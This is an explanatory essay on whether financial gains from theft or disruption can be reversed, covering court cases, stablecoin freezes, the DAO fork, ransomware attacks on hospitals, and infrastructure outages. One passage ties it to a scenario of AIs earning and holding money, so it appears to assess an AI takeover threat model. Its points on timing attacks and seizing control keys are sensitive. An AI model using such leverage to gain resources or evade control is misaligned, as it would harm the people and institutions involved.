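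A federal judge ruled for Revlon's lenders in February 2021, but an appeals court reversed the decision in September 2022. It found that Revlon's debt was not due for another three years and that the managers had seen enough warning signs that they should have asked questions, according to Loeb & Loeb (2022). After the first ruling, banks that administer loans began writing a duty to return mistaken payments into their contracts.

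Citibank waited two years for this ruling even though the recipients were well-known firms within reach of New York's courts. A thief could not use the lenders' defence, because nobody owes him anything, but a supplier he pays might. If the bill is genuine and the supplier doesn't suspect that the money is stolen, the supplier can often keep it. The victim then has to seek repayment from the thief or claim whatever he bought.

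### Nickel trades in London

Traders can lose a gain even when they have broken no rule. The price of nickel for delivery in three months rose 69 percent on 7 March 2022 and more than doubled early on 8 March, according to Freshfields' *The English Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of LME nickel crisis claims*. The London Metal Exchange (LME) suspended nickel trading at 8:15 that morning. At 12:05 it announced it was cancelling all nickel trades from 8 March, worth about $12 billion, but it let trades from 7 March stand.

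In *Elliott Associates v London Metal Exchange* (2023), High Court judges Swift and Bright traced the exchange's power to cancel trades to a contract. Trading Regulation 22 lets the exchange cancel any trade where it "considers it appropriate", and everyone who trades there, including customers who deal through a member, has to accept the rules. The law behind the rules requires exchanges to be able to cancel trades in exceptional cases.

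The judges also explained that an LME trade becomes binding in stages. Two traders agree a price, the exchange's systems check that their orders match, and the clearing house then becomes the buyer to one and the seller to the other. Until that happens, neither trader has a contract that can produce a profit.

The investment firm Elliott said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profits, and Jane Street put its loss at about $15 million. Both lost in the High Court, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal upholds dismissal of claims for nickel trading losses* (2024). The court accepted that Elliott's agreements were property, but held that they had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel, according to Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*.

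Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reports that, according to the appeal ruling, letting the trades stand risked a "death spiral" in the metals market. When the price jumped, traders who had bet on a fall owed the clearing house more margin, which it could demand within an hour. Traders who could not pay would have defaulted, and the clearing house would have had to take over their positions while the price was still rising.

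American exchanges cancelled only the most extreme trades after the 2010 Flash Crash and Knight Capital's accident in 2012. An exchange usually lets a bad trade stand, because traders would stop relying on its prices if it often changed them afterwards.

### Issuers that can freeze a balance

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. Tether issues the largest, USDT. People send USDT to one another over public blockchains, but Tether's software lets it block an address. The holder of a blocked address cannot move the tokens there, even with the right secret key. To compensate a victim, Tether can issue new tokens in place of the frozen ones.

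Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion, or about 17 percent, to victims and law enforcement, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack* (2026). Some of the frozen tokens belonged to people or governments under sanctions, so there was no theft victim to repay in those cases.

The hardest test of these powers came on 29 October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than four times the loss in the Bybit hack, then the largest such theft. The FBI blamed North Korea. Most of the money left within about 20 minutes, and Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion within half an hour of the attack. Four issuers together froze about $2.67 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets*.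 The thieves still held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them. Within a week they had used more than 20,000 wallets to hide the trail, according to Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack*.

Getting the money back is much slower than freezing it. In November the US government asked a court to let it take ownership of $1.1 billion of the frozen tokens as proceeds of crime. By then it had counted $2.9 billion in assets frozen, seized or returned, according to Texas Border Business' *U.S. Seeks to Recover Over $1B Stolen by North Korea*. In December Binance received the first $27.8 million, less than half a percent of its loss. Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, explains that BitGo, which issued the stablecoin Binance recovered, moved the tokens out of the thieves' wallet without the thieves'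 consent. Binance had already covered its customers' losses from its own funds.

### The DAO and the chain that refused the fork

Ether has no issuer, but its users once recovered stolen ether from a thief. In 2016, thousands of people put ether into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The program paid each withdrawal before updating the investor's balance. The thief wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal, so the fund kept paying out against the same balance.

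| Date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The thief moves about 3.6 million ether into an offshoot of the fund, whose rules block withdrawals for about four weeks |
| Late June | Developers propose software that would refuse to process transfers of the stolen ether, then drop it because attackers could use it to clog the network |
| Mid-July | In an online poll, holders of a small fraction of all ether vote heavily for moving the money back |
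| 20 July | New software moves the fund's ether to a program from which investors can withdraw it |
| From 20 July | Some users keep running the old software, and the ledger splits in two |

The new software left the theft in the record and reassigned the stolen ether. On the original chain, which its supporters named Ethereum Classic, the thief's coins stayed where they were. Everyone who had held ether before the split held coins on both chains after it, and within days people were trading the Classic coins for money. The thief therefore kept something of value, although much less than he had taken.

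Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026) values the stolen ether at $50 million to $60 million, a third of the fund. The law firm notes that the chain that took the money back is now called Ethereum. No court ordered the change. It worked because most users, developers and exchanges chose to adopt the new software.

The circumstances were unusually favourable to a reversal. The lock on withdrawals gave people a month to argue, The DAO held about a seventh of all ether, and the network was only a year old. Today a similar change would affect many more businesses that had nothing to do with the theft. Changing bitcoin's ledger would be harder still. A company called Tulip Trading sued bitcoin's developers in England, arguing that they had a duty to help owners of lost or stolen coins. In 2023 the Court of Appeal let the claim go forward without deciding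 whether they had that duty.

### Kelp DAO and Arbitrum

A small council can act much faster than a whole network. On 18 April 2026 thieves attacked Kelp DAO, whose rsETH tokens are supposed to be backed by ether. Kelp had set up its bridge, software for moving assets between blockchains, to require approval from only one verifier for each message. The thieves got approval for a false message about the backing and received 116,500 rsETH, nominally worth about $292 million. They pledged these tokens to lending programs and borrowed about $236 million in ether.

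The thieves behind the Kelp DAO exploit moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, to Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum has a 12-member Security Council that can change its software if nine members sign. On 21 April the council replaced the program through which instructions enter the network with a version that could send an instruction as though it came from the thieves' address. The council used this version to move the ether to a new address, then restored the old program. These steps took place in a single Ethereum transaction, so the thieves had no chance to react. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governing body can release the money, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026).

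The council had secured about 24 percent of the reported loss. Shortly afterwards, the thieves moved about $175 million into two new wallets and began sending it through services that hide its origin, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026).

Courts can also order people with this kind of technical power to use it. Travers Smith describes a 2023 English High Court order against the company behind Oasis, a lending application. The company had to exploit a known flaw in its own software to retrieve assets that a thief had deposited there after a $320 million hack.

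### The Prince Group's bitcoin

Someone who controls an asset may wait years to learn whether they can legally keep it. In October 2025 the US government filed a forfeiture claim to about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion. The complaint names the coins themselves as the defendants (US Department of Justice, 2025), so the case can continue even though Chen Zhi, the man at its centre, is now in China (Cioffi, 2026, *Byteing Back*).

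Prosecutors allege that Chen used his Cambodian conglomerate, Prince Group, to run a criminal group that held trafficked workers in compounds, forced them to defraud people around the world, and laundered the money through a bitcoin mining business called LuBian. Chen denies the charges. His lawyers have asked the court to dismiss the forfeiture case, arguing that the government has not linked the coins to any crime.

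It is also unclear how the government got the coins. Bloomberg's *US's Mysterious $15 Billion Crypto Haul Faces Questions in Court* (2026) reports that someone took them from LuBian in December 2020 and that they barely moved until June 2024. More than a year later, the United States announced that it held them, without explaining how it got them. A Chinese state agency has accused the United States of the original hack, but no court has tested that claim.

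In March 2026 the court allowed hundreds of people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pursue the coins, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 bitcoin* (2025). The claimants hold judgments against Iran and argue that LuBian was an arm of the Iranian state, which prosecutors dispute. The court had not yet ruled on who owns the coins or whether they came from fraud. By then their value had fallen to about $9 billion.

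A British case has taken even longer, and the victims still do not have the money after eight years. In 2018, London police seized devices controlling more than 61,000 bitcoin from Zhimin Qian, who had defrauded investors in China and later pleaded guilty to money laundering. In October 2026 a judge ruled that Chinese law governs the investors' claims but did not decide who owns the coins, according to The Block's *UK High Court rules Chinese law governs claims over $5 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports that a court in Tianjin has taken up a request to confiscate the same bitcoin.

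Forfeiture cases can end quickly when nobody contests them. Law360's *Forfeiture Order Issued In Suit Over Alleged North Korean 'Cryptocurrency Heist'* (2026) describes a March 2026 default judgment in which a judge in Washington gave the US government frozen cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had allegedly stolen.

### Conditions for reversal

| Case | Who could act | When they acted | Result |
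|---|---|---|---|
| Citibank | An appeals court | After two years | Lenders had to return the remaining $500 million |
| Nickel trades | The exchange | Within about 12 hours | All $12 billion of that day's trades cancelled |
| The DAO | Ethereum's users | After 33 days | Ether returned on one chain but not on the other |
| Kelp DAO | Nine of 12 council members | After three days | About 24 percent secured |
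| Binance | Stablecoin issuers, mainly | Tether within 30 minutes | About 43 percent frozen at first, less than 1 percent returned by December |

Someone found a way to intervene in each of these cases, so they overstate how often victims succeed. Speed alone does not explain the results. Ethereum's users had weeks because the thief could not withdraw the money, while the stablecoin issuers had minutes and could not reach the stolen bitcoin. The victim has to notice the theft before the money moves beyond the reach of whoever can reverse the transfer.

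Reversing a transaction is also easier when one person or body has clear authority to decide. The LME's managers could cancel trades without the traders agreeing that it was fair, whereas Ethereum's users had to persuade one another, and some never accepted the result. When several courts or groups of victims claim the same assets, they may all agree that the original owner should lose them but disagree for years about who should get them.

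A court order also needs someone to carry it out. Enforcing the Dhaka court's order against RCBC depends on Philippine cooperation, and orders against North Korea's hackers can be enforced only through the exchanges and stablecoin issuers the hackers use.

The claim that digital gains are always reversible is weakest for money earned lawfully. Usually nobody has grounds to take back a remote worker's pay for work she was hired to do, or a trader's profit from a good forecast. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would start by earning money in these ways. A government could still freeze the earnings, as Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022, but it would first have to find out whose money it was.

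### Stealing the power to reverse

If software lets an authorised group override the ledger, anyone who takes over that group's keys could override it too. An intruder with nine of the Arbitrum council's keys could in principle move other people's ether as easily as the council moved the thieves' ether. Someone who took over a stablecoin's controls might freeze ordinary users' tokens and demand a ransom, or issue new tokens to himself and sell them before the company noticed.

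Thieves took administrative control of Drift, a trading platform, on 1 April 2026. Travers Smith recounts that they posed as a trading firm, met people who worked on Drift at conferences in several countries, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then obtained signed approvals from members of Drift's security council, which gave them control. They made the platform accept a worthless token as collateral, removed the limits on withdrawals and took about $285 million in 12 minutes.

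Someone had to attend the conferences in person, but the theft itself required only the approvals. Drift's administrative decisions took effect without a mandatory delay. A delay of a day or two might have given users time to see the changes and withdraw their money. The same delay at Arbitrum would have warned the Kelp thieves that the council was about to take $71 million from them.

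## Hospital data and case reports on ransomware

Ransomware gangs get their victims to send the money, so they do not need to forge a payment or take over anyone's keys. Their software encrypts files, making them unreadable without a secret key, which the gang offers to sell. Many gangs also copy the files first and threaten to publish them, which gives even a victim with good backups a reason to pay. The software's developers often leave the break-ins to "affiliates" and split the ransom with them, as Cybernews' *Qilin hacker caught in Japan and handed over to Germany* describes for the Qilin gang.

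A gang that has encrypted a hospital's records can bargain over restoring them, but it cannot tell the doctors what to do. Demanding a ransom also reveals the intrusion, so the victim starts looking for ways to shut the gang out.

A made-up example shows what the key is worth. Suppose a hospital loses $300,000 a day while its systems are down. It would need 20 days to rebuild them from backups or 12 days with the gang's key, and it thinks the key has an 80 percent chance of working:

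0.8 × (20 − 12) × $300,000 = $1.92 million

If better backups cut the rebuilding time to 13 days, the decryption key would be worth only $240,000. The hospital might pay more to protect its patients or keep their data private, or less if it thought paying would attract other gangs.

### Costa Rica refuses to pay

Conti, a gang based in Russia, attacked Costa Rica's Ministry of Finance on the night of 17 April 2022. Over the following weeks, attackers targeted nearly 30 public institutions, including the science and labour ministries, the weather institute, the state internet provider and the electricity service of the city of Cartago. Conti demanded $10 million. President Carlos Alvarado, who had three weeks left in office, refused to pay.

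The finance ministry shut down its systems for filing taxes and clearing goods through customs. Customs officers went back to paper forms, and containers piled up. Taxpayers had to work out what they owed by hand and pay at a bank. Estimates at the time put the cost to businesses at about $30 million a day, though some of that trade was probably only delayed. The payroll system was down too, so the ministry reused earlier payrolls, and some teachers were underpaid or not paid at all.

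Rodrigo Chaves became president of Costa Rica on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day, which let agencies buy equipment and assistance more quickly. He later said the country was "at war". Conti doubled its demand to $20 million, said it was determined to overthrow the government, and urged Costa Ricans to go into the streets and demand that Chaves pay.

Nobody tried to overthrow Chaves. Costa Ricans had elected him only a month before he took office, and the police and legislature had no reason to take orders from a foreign gang. Some unpaid teachers protested, but only to get their wages. Conti had also published almost all the data it claimed to have stolen, so it had little left to threaten to release. The gang began closing down later in May. It had publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made victims afraid that paying it would violate sanctions, and the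 security company AdvIntel argued that the attack was partly a publicity stunt to cover the gang's breakup.

On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs Costa Rica's public hospitals. Staff switched off the digital patient records and kept records on paper, and the hospitals rescheduled tens of thousands of appointments. The government also refused to pay Hive. The finance ministry restored its main tax and customs systems in June, about two months after the first attack.

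Conti's final demand, about $4 per Costa Rican, was less than businesses were losing in a single day by the estimate above. If the government had considered only those losses, it might well have paid. But paying would not have repaired the systems at once, and would have shown other gangs that Costa Rica could be made to pay.

### Deaths in American hospitals

The best evidence on how ransomware affects patients comes from *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a study of American hospitals. An earlier manuscript by McGlave and colleagues describes the data, which cover 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The economists linked the attacks to claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

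The number of patients treated at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). McGlave and colleagues found that 26 percent fewer patients arrived by ambulance and that neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients.

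Deaths are harder to compare. Patients who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently left, because sick people stay longer. The economists therefore measured the gap between these groups at the attacked hospitals and subtracted the same gap at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state:

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A₁ is the death rate among patients in an attacked hospital when the attack began, and A₀ is the rate among patients whose stays had ended in the previous five weeks. C₁ and C₀ are the same rates at the comparison hospitals. The calculation also adjusts for age, illness and other differences between patients.

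In the study's appendix, Neprash and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks raised the death rate at attacked hospitals by 1.27 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 0.4 to 2.1), a 34 percent increase relative to the average rate of 3.74 percent. When they used hospitals attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.40 points, or 38 percent. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the first estimate to 1.15 points, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Deaths at neighbouring hospitals did not rise significantly.

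The results also depend on which hospitals the economists compared. With a broader comparison group, the earlier manuscript found an increase of only 0.77 points, and it found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital might have died soon afterwards anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a lasting difference.

Risky Biz News' *Ransomware attacks increase hospital mortality rates* reports a 2023 estimate by economists that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over six years. The estimate is rough and leaves out patients with other insurance. Many attacks do much less damage. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* counts 374 attacks on American health care organisations in the same period, 44 percent of which disrupted care.

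### Ireland, Change Healthcare and London

A year before it attacked Costa Rica, Conti broke into Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). On 14 May 2021 the HSE shut down all its computer systems to stop the ransomware from spreading. Hospitals cancelled many appointments, and staff wrote notes and test results on paper. The government refused to pay the ransom, which the press reported as $20 million.

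Six days later Conti gave the HSE the key for free but still threatened to publish patients' data. Even with the key, the HSE needed until September to restore nearly all its systems, because it had to clean and check thousands of machines before staff could use them safely. A victim that pays for a key may therefore save much less time than it hopes.

Change Healthcare, an American medical payments hub owned by UnitedHealth Group, was handling about 15 billion transactions a year when the gang ALPHV encrypted its systems in February 2024. The intruders had used a stolen password to enter a remote-access service without multi-factor authentication. Pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals and doctors could not send many of their bills. In an American Hospital Association survey, 74 percent of hospitals said the attack had directly affected patient care.

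UnitedHealth paid $22 million, but ALPHV's leaders reportedly kept all of it and disappeared. The affiliate who carried out the attack said he still had the stolen data, and another gang then tried to extort UnitedHealth with it. UnitedHealth put its costs for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom. It also lent about $9 billion to doctors and hospitals that were waiting for payments. Few companies could have lent that much, and without the loans some practices might have closed.

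Synnovis is a laboratory company that tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in London. Qilin, the gang that later attacked the brewer Asahi, encrypted Synnovis's systems on 3 June 2024. Hospitals could not match blood to patients as quickly as usual, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most people, and supplies ran short. The attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments, according to the BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death*. NHS England told patients in *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* that urgent and emergency services were still available as usual.

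The Independent reports that health officials confirmed the attack had harmed 170 patients. One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly, and the hospital's investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. Claims Journal (2025) calls this the first known case of health officials publicly linking a death to a cyberattack. Unlike insurance claims, an investigation of one death can examine what happened to that patient, but it cannot show how many other deaths an attack caused.

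Synnovis and the hospitals it served decided together not to pay the ransom (Cluley, 2026, *Police arrest Qilin ransomware suspect on holiday*). Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* reports that Qilin then published more than 400 gigabytes of stolen data, and that Synnovis took nearly 18 months to finish investigating the breach. In October 2026 Japan extradited a Russian man to Germany on suspicion of being a key member of Qilin. Cluley writes that British police are considering whether their own inquiry could lead to a charge of unlawful killing.

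### A fuel pipeline and a bond dealer

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the American East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the DarkSide gang encrypted computers in its business network. The company itself shut the pipeline down as a precaution and restarted it five days later. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. The government let lorry drivers work longer hours to deliver more fuel.

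Colonial paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The decryption software it received was so slow that the company relied heavily on its own backups. In June the Justice Department seized 63.7 of the coins, or 85 percent, but the price of bitcoin had fallen and they were worth $2.3 million. The FBI had the private key to the address that held them but did not explain how it got the key.

The shutdown drew more attention to DarkSide than the group could handle. The group said that it wanted money and had not meant to cause trouble for society. Within a week, it said it had lost access to its servers and was closing.

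In November 2023 ransomware hit the New York unit of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), the world's largest bank by assets. The unit settled trades in US government bonds for other firms. It could not send settlement instructions electronically, so a messenger carried the details across Manhattan on a USB stick, Bloomberg reported. The unit temporarily owed BNY Mellon, the bank that settles most such trades, about $9 billion, and its parent put in money to cover the debt.

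The messenger was useful only because the people at the other end knew ICBC and agreed to accept instructions on a USB stick. The parent company's money probably mattered more, since a smaller dealer with the same debt might have failed. The wider bond market kept working, although some traders had to trade through other firms. The gang LockBit claimed ICBC had paid a ransom, but the bank never confirmed this.

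### How much victims pay

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransom payments in 2025 and expects the total to reach $900 million as it identifies more of them, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Its 2024 figure rose the same way, from $813 million to $892 million. Payments were therefore roughly flat, although gangs claimed 50 percent more attacks in 2025. The 2025 payments equal about a quarter of the $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency that Chainalysis says thieves took that year.

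Chainalysis estimates that 28 percent of ransomware victims paid in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* puts the rate at 78.9 percent in 2022 and 63.8 percent in 2024. The sudden drop may partly reflect gangs claiming victims they had barely harmed. The median payment rose to nearly $60,000.

*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, found that attackers encrypted data in 56 percent of attacks, and that 48 percent of the organisations whose data they encrypted paid. If no other victims paid, about 27 percent of all the organisations attacked would have done so (0.56 × 0.48), which is close to Chainalysis's rate. The match may be a coincidence, because some victims pay only to stop a gang from publishing their data.

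Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency and Sophos sells protection against attacks, so both benefit when customers worry about ransomware. Neither can see every payment. Estimates for a single gang can also differ widely. German investigators say Qilin demanded $2.9 billion over four years and received more than $140 million, about 5 percent, according to The Insider's *Japan extradites Russian man to Germany over role in Qilin ransomware group* (2026). Cybernews cites the security company Rapid7's estimate of $193 million in nine months.

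Victims who pay often bargain first. New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) describes a clinic that could not treat patients and negotiated a demand down from $1.5 million to $435,000 over a weekend. It paid and was running again by the end of Monday. The clinic recovered faster than Costa Rica or Ireland, which both refused to pay, but it had far fewer systems to restore.

### Repeated attacks, threats to life and war

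A more determined attacker might get further than these gangs did. A country that can work with paper records for two months might not manage it for two years, and an attacker with many hidden ways into its networks could strike again after each recovery. But Change Healthcare's experience would give a government good reason to doubt that paying would end the attacks, and each attack would give the victim a chance to find and close one of the ways in.

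Victims seem more willing to pay when the public depends on them. Sophos found that 72 percent of state and local governments whose data attackers had encrypted paid the ransom, the highest rate of any sector. Threatening lives can also frighten the attackers. In 2020 a gang that meant to extort a university in Düsseldorf disabled its hospital instead, and handed over the decryption key when police explained the mistake. An ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors later concluded they could not prove the delay had caused her death.

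Governments can also make it harder for victims to pay. Britain announced in July 2025 that it planned to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. The ban would make the hospitals it covers less attractive targets for gangs that want money, but it would not deter attackers who want to cause harm.

Nearly all these gangs asked for money, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a victim would accept a political demand. Sony Pictures briefly accepted one in 2014. Hackers whom the United States linked to North Korea wiped the company's computers and published its emails, then threatened violence against cinemas that showed *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. Sony had kept to its release plans after the damage to its computers, but cancelled the release when the threats led the largest chains to refuse the film. After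 public criticism, Sony released the film online and in a few hundred cinemas about a week later.

In a war, an attacker may benefit from disrupting a network even if the victim agrees to nothing. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's satellite network, which Ukraine's armed forces also used. Even a few hours of confusion could have helped the troops advance. But Ukrainian forces used other channels, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

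American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese government hackers had hidden inside networks that run energy, water and transport so that they could disrupt these services in a future conflict. China denies this. If the agencies are right, the hackers could slow an American military response when delay mattered most, but China would still need ships and soldiers to take advantage of the delay.

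## Accidental outages and models of shared infrastructure

An attacker who wanted to stop many services at once would look for a supplier they share. Such suppliers also fail by accident, and these outages show how much depends on them, because nobody chose the target or the timing. Customers often learn only during an outage which of their systems need the supplier and how well those systems can work without it.

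An accidental outage is still a poor model of an attack. The supplier wants to repair the fault, and its customers and the authorities help, so most outages are short. An attacker could choose the busiest day, destroy the backups first, or break the system again after each repair. But a faulty update comes from a company whose instructions the customers' machines already accept, and an attacker would first have to gain that access.

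### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike is an American security company whose Falcon software monitors customers' computers for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows computers a routine update, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The update contained rules for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data.

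According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rules could refer to 21 pieces of information about each event, but the Falcon software on the customer's computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the 21st, so Falcon had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st item that did not exist, reached into memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed. The program that checked updates before release had approved this one because it was also designed on the assumption that there would be 21 items.

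Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. A fault there stops the whole computer, whereas a crash in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. This part of Falcon also loads early during startup to catch malware that starts early. Computers that restarted therefore loaded Falcon, read the faulty file and crashed again, usually before they could download a corrected one.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout that time were not affected. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once, and it now releases rule updates to small groups first.

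The CrowdStrike outage left more than 8 million Windows computers stuck restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft put the number at 8.5 million, or less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. That percentage is a poor measure of the damage because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, banks and hospitals, where one crash can affect far more people than a crash on a home computer. A crashed check-in system, for example, can strand a planeload of passengers.

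Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Health care lost $1.94 billion of this, banking $1.15 billion and airlines $860 million. These figures come from a model, and Parametrix sells insurance against outages. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days, put its own loss at $500 million, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike Reveals Root Cause of Global System Outages* (2024). Other airlines recovered much sooner. Delta sued CrowdStrike, which blamed Delta's own systems for its slow recovery.

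Withdrawing the update did not repair computers that had already crashed. Someone usually had to start each one in a recovery mode, delete the faulty file and restart it. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit key, which some companies kept on servers that had crashed as well. Restarting a machine many times sometimes worked, because it could download the corrected file before crashing again. Administrators could repair many cloud servers remotely, but someone often had to visit tills and airport screens in person. If each of the 8.5 million machines had taken 15 minutes of someone's time, the repairs would have occupied about 1,000 people for a year.

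CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but recovery took about ten days. The company introduced automated repairs on 22 July and reports that more than 97 percent of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 24 July and about 99 percent by 29 July. Someone who sent such an update deliberately could remotely cause a great deal of physical work.

### Cloud companies, a fire and a cooling system

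Cloud companies rent out computing power and storage, and some also carry their customers' internet traffic. Three of the largest had serious failures within a month in late 2025, and two other outages that autumn began with physical faults.

| Failure in 2025 | Cause | Time to recover | Some of what stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean government data centre, 26 September | Battery fire | Weeks for most systems | Digital identity cards, post office banking |
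| Amazon Web Services, 20 October | Two automatic processes interfered with each other | About 15 hours | Payment apps, messaging, some British bank services |
| Microsoft Azure, 29 October | Faulty configuration change | About 8 hours | Airline check-in, a vote in the Scottish Parliament |
| Cloudflare, 18 November | A file that was too large | About 3 hours for most traffic | X, ChatGPT and many other websites |
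| CME futures exchange, 27–28 November | Cooling failure | About 10 hours | Trading in futures on shares, oil, gold and government bonds |

Amazon's failure began in Northern Virginia, in the automatic system that maintains the internet address of one of its databases. One process applied an out-of-date plan just as another was deleting old plans, which left the address record empty. Programs could no longer find the database, although it still worked. Engineers corrected the record by hand within three hours, but by then the system that starts new virtual servers had fallen so far behind that full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage also affected customers in other countries, because some of Amazon's worldwide services depend on Virginia.

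Cloudflare's failure closely resembled CrowdStrike's. A database change doubled the size of a file Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors, and the program that read the file crashed because it could not handle so many entries. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Such an outage may therefore hide an attacker for a while, but the supplier's best engineers will be looking for the cause.

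These companies recovered in hours because their machines were intact and they could restore an earlier version. The South Korean government could not restore all of its systems this way after a fire at its data centre in Daejeon, which began when a lithium battery ignited while workers were moving batteries. Officials shut down more than 600 systems, and offices accepted paper applications in the meantime. The fire destroyed about 96 of the systems and 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which the government had never copied to another site because there were so many. Estonia keeps backup registers in Luxembourg, which would survive a similar fire in Estonia.

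CME runs its futures exchange from a data centre near Chicago that belongs to another company, CyrusOne. The cooling plant failed there on the night of 27 November, and CyrusOne later said that staff had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather. CME had a backup site but did not switch to it because it expected a quick repair. Traders kept their positions but could not adjust them for about ten hours. Few people were trading because it was the night after Thanksgiving. The same halt could have done far more damage on a day of panic, and an attacker could wait for such a day.

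### A bank that receives but cannot send

A large bank is also a shared supplier, since thousands of other banks rely on its payments to fund their own. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020) estimated what would happen if a cyberattack stopped one of the five most active banks on Fedwire from sending payments for a day. The three economists, all then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, used records of real payments from 2018.

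A bank that cannot send payments on Fedwire still receives them, so an attacked bank would accumulate money that it normally passes on to others. This happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when several large banks stopped operating and payments to them got stuck. According to Money and Banking, the Federal Reserve lent money and bought government bonds to replace the missing funds.

The economists assume that the attacked bank sends nothing all day and that every other bank makes exactly the payments it really made on that date. They then recalculate each bank's balance at the end of the day and call the bank impaired if it has fallen below a threshold:

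threshold = average balance over the previous 30 days − 2 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the balance normally varies from day to day.

Suppose Bank A, the victim, would have sent $12 billion to Bank B and $3 billion to Bank C. Bank B's balance averages $30 billion with a standard deviation of $4 billion, so its threshold is $22 billion. Bank C's balance averages $10 billion with a standard deviation of $2 billion, so its threshold is $6 billion.

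| | Normal end of day | After the attack | Threshold | Impaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | $20 billion | $35 billion | | Attacked |
| Bank B | $30 billion | $18 billion | $22 billion | Yes |
| Bank C | $10 billion | $7 billion | $6 billion | No |

The three banks hold $60 billion in both cases, but $15 billion of it is now stuck at Bank A. Of the other two banks, Bank B is impaired. If Bank B has $900 billion in assets and Bank C has $100 billion, the impaired share of those two banks is 50 percent by number and 90 percent by assets.

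The real network is similarly lopsided. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an attack on one of the top five banks impaired about 6 percent of the other banks on average, but the impaired banks held 38 percent of the assets. In the published article, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the share of the network at 31 percent. An impaired bank may still be able to pay. Bank B, for example, is impaired with $18 billion in its account and could go on paying for some time. The threshold for impairment is an unusually low balance, which the economists chose because they could not observe how much money each bank thinks it needs.

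A well-informed attacker could do more harm. Anyone can look up which days usually have heavy payments, and attacks on those days had about 11 percent more effect than attacks on an average day. An attacker who knew when the target itself had large payments to make could add about 25 percent, and one who somehow picked the worst day of the year could add about 63 percent.

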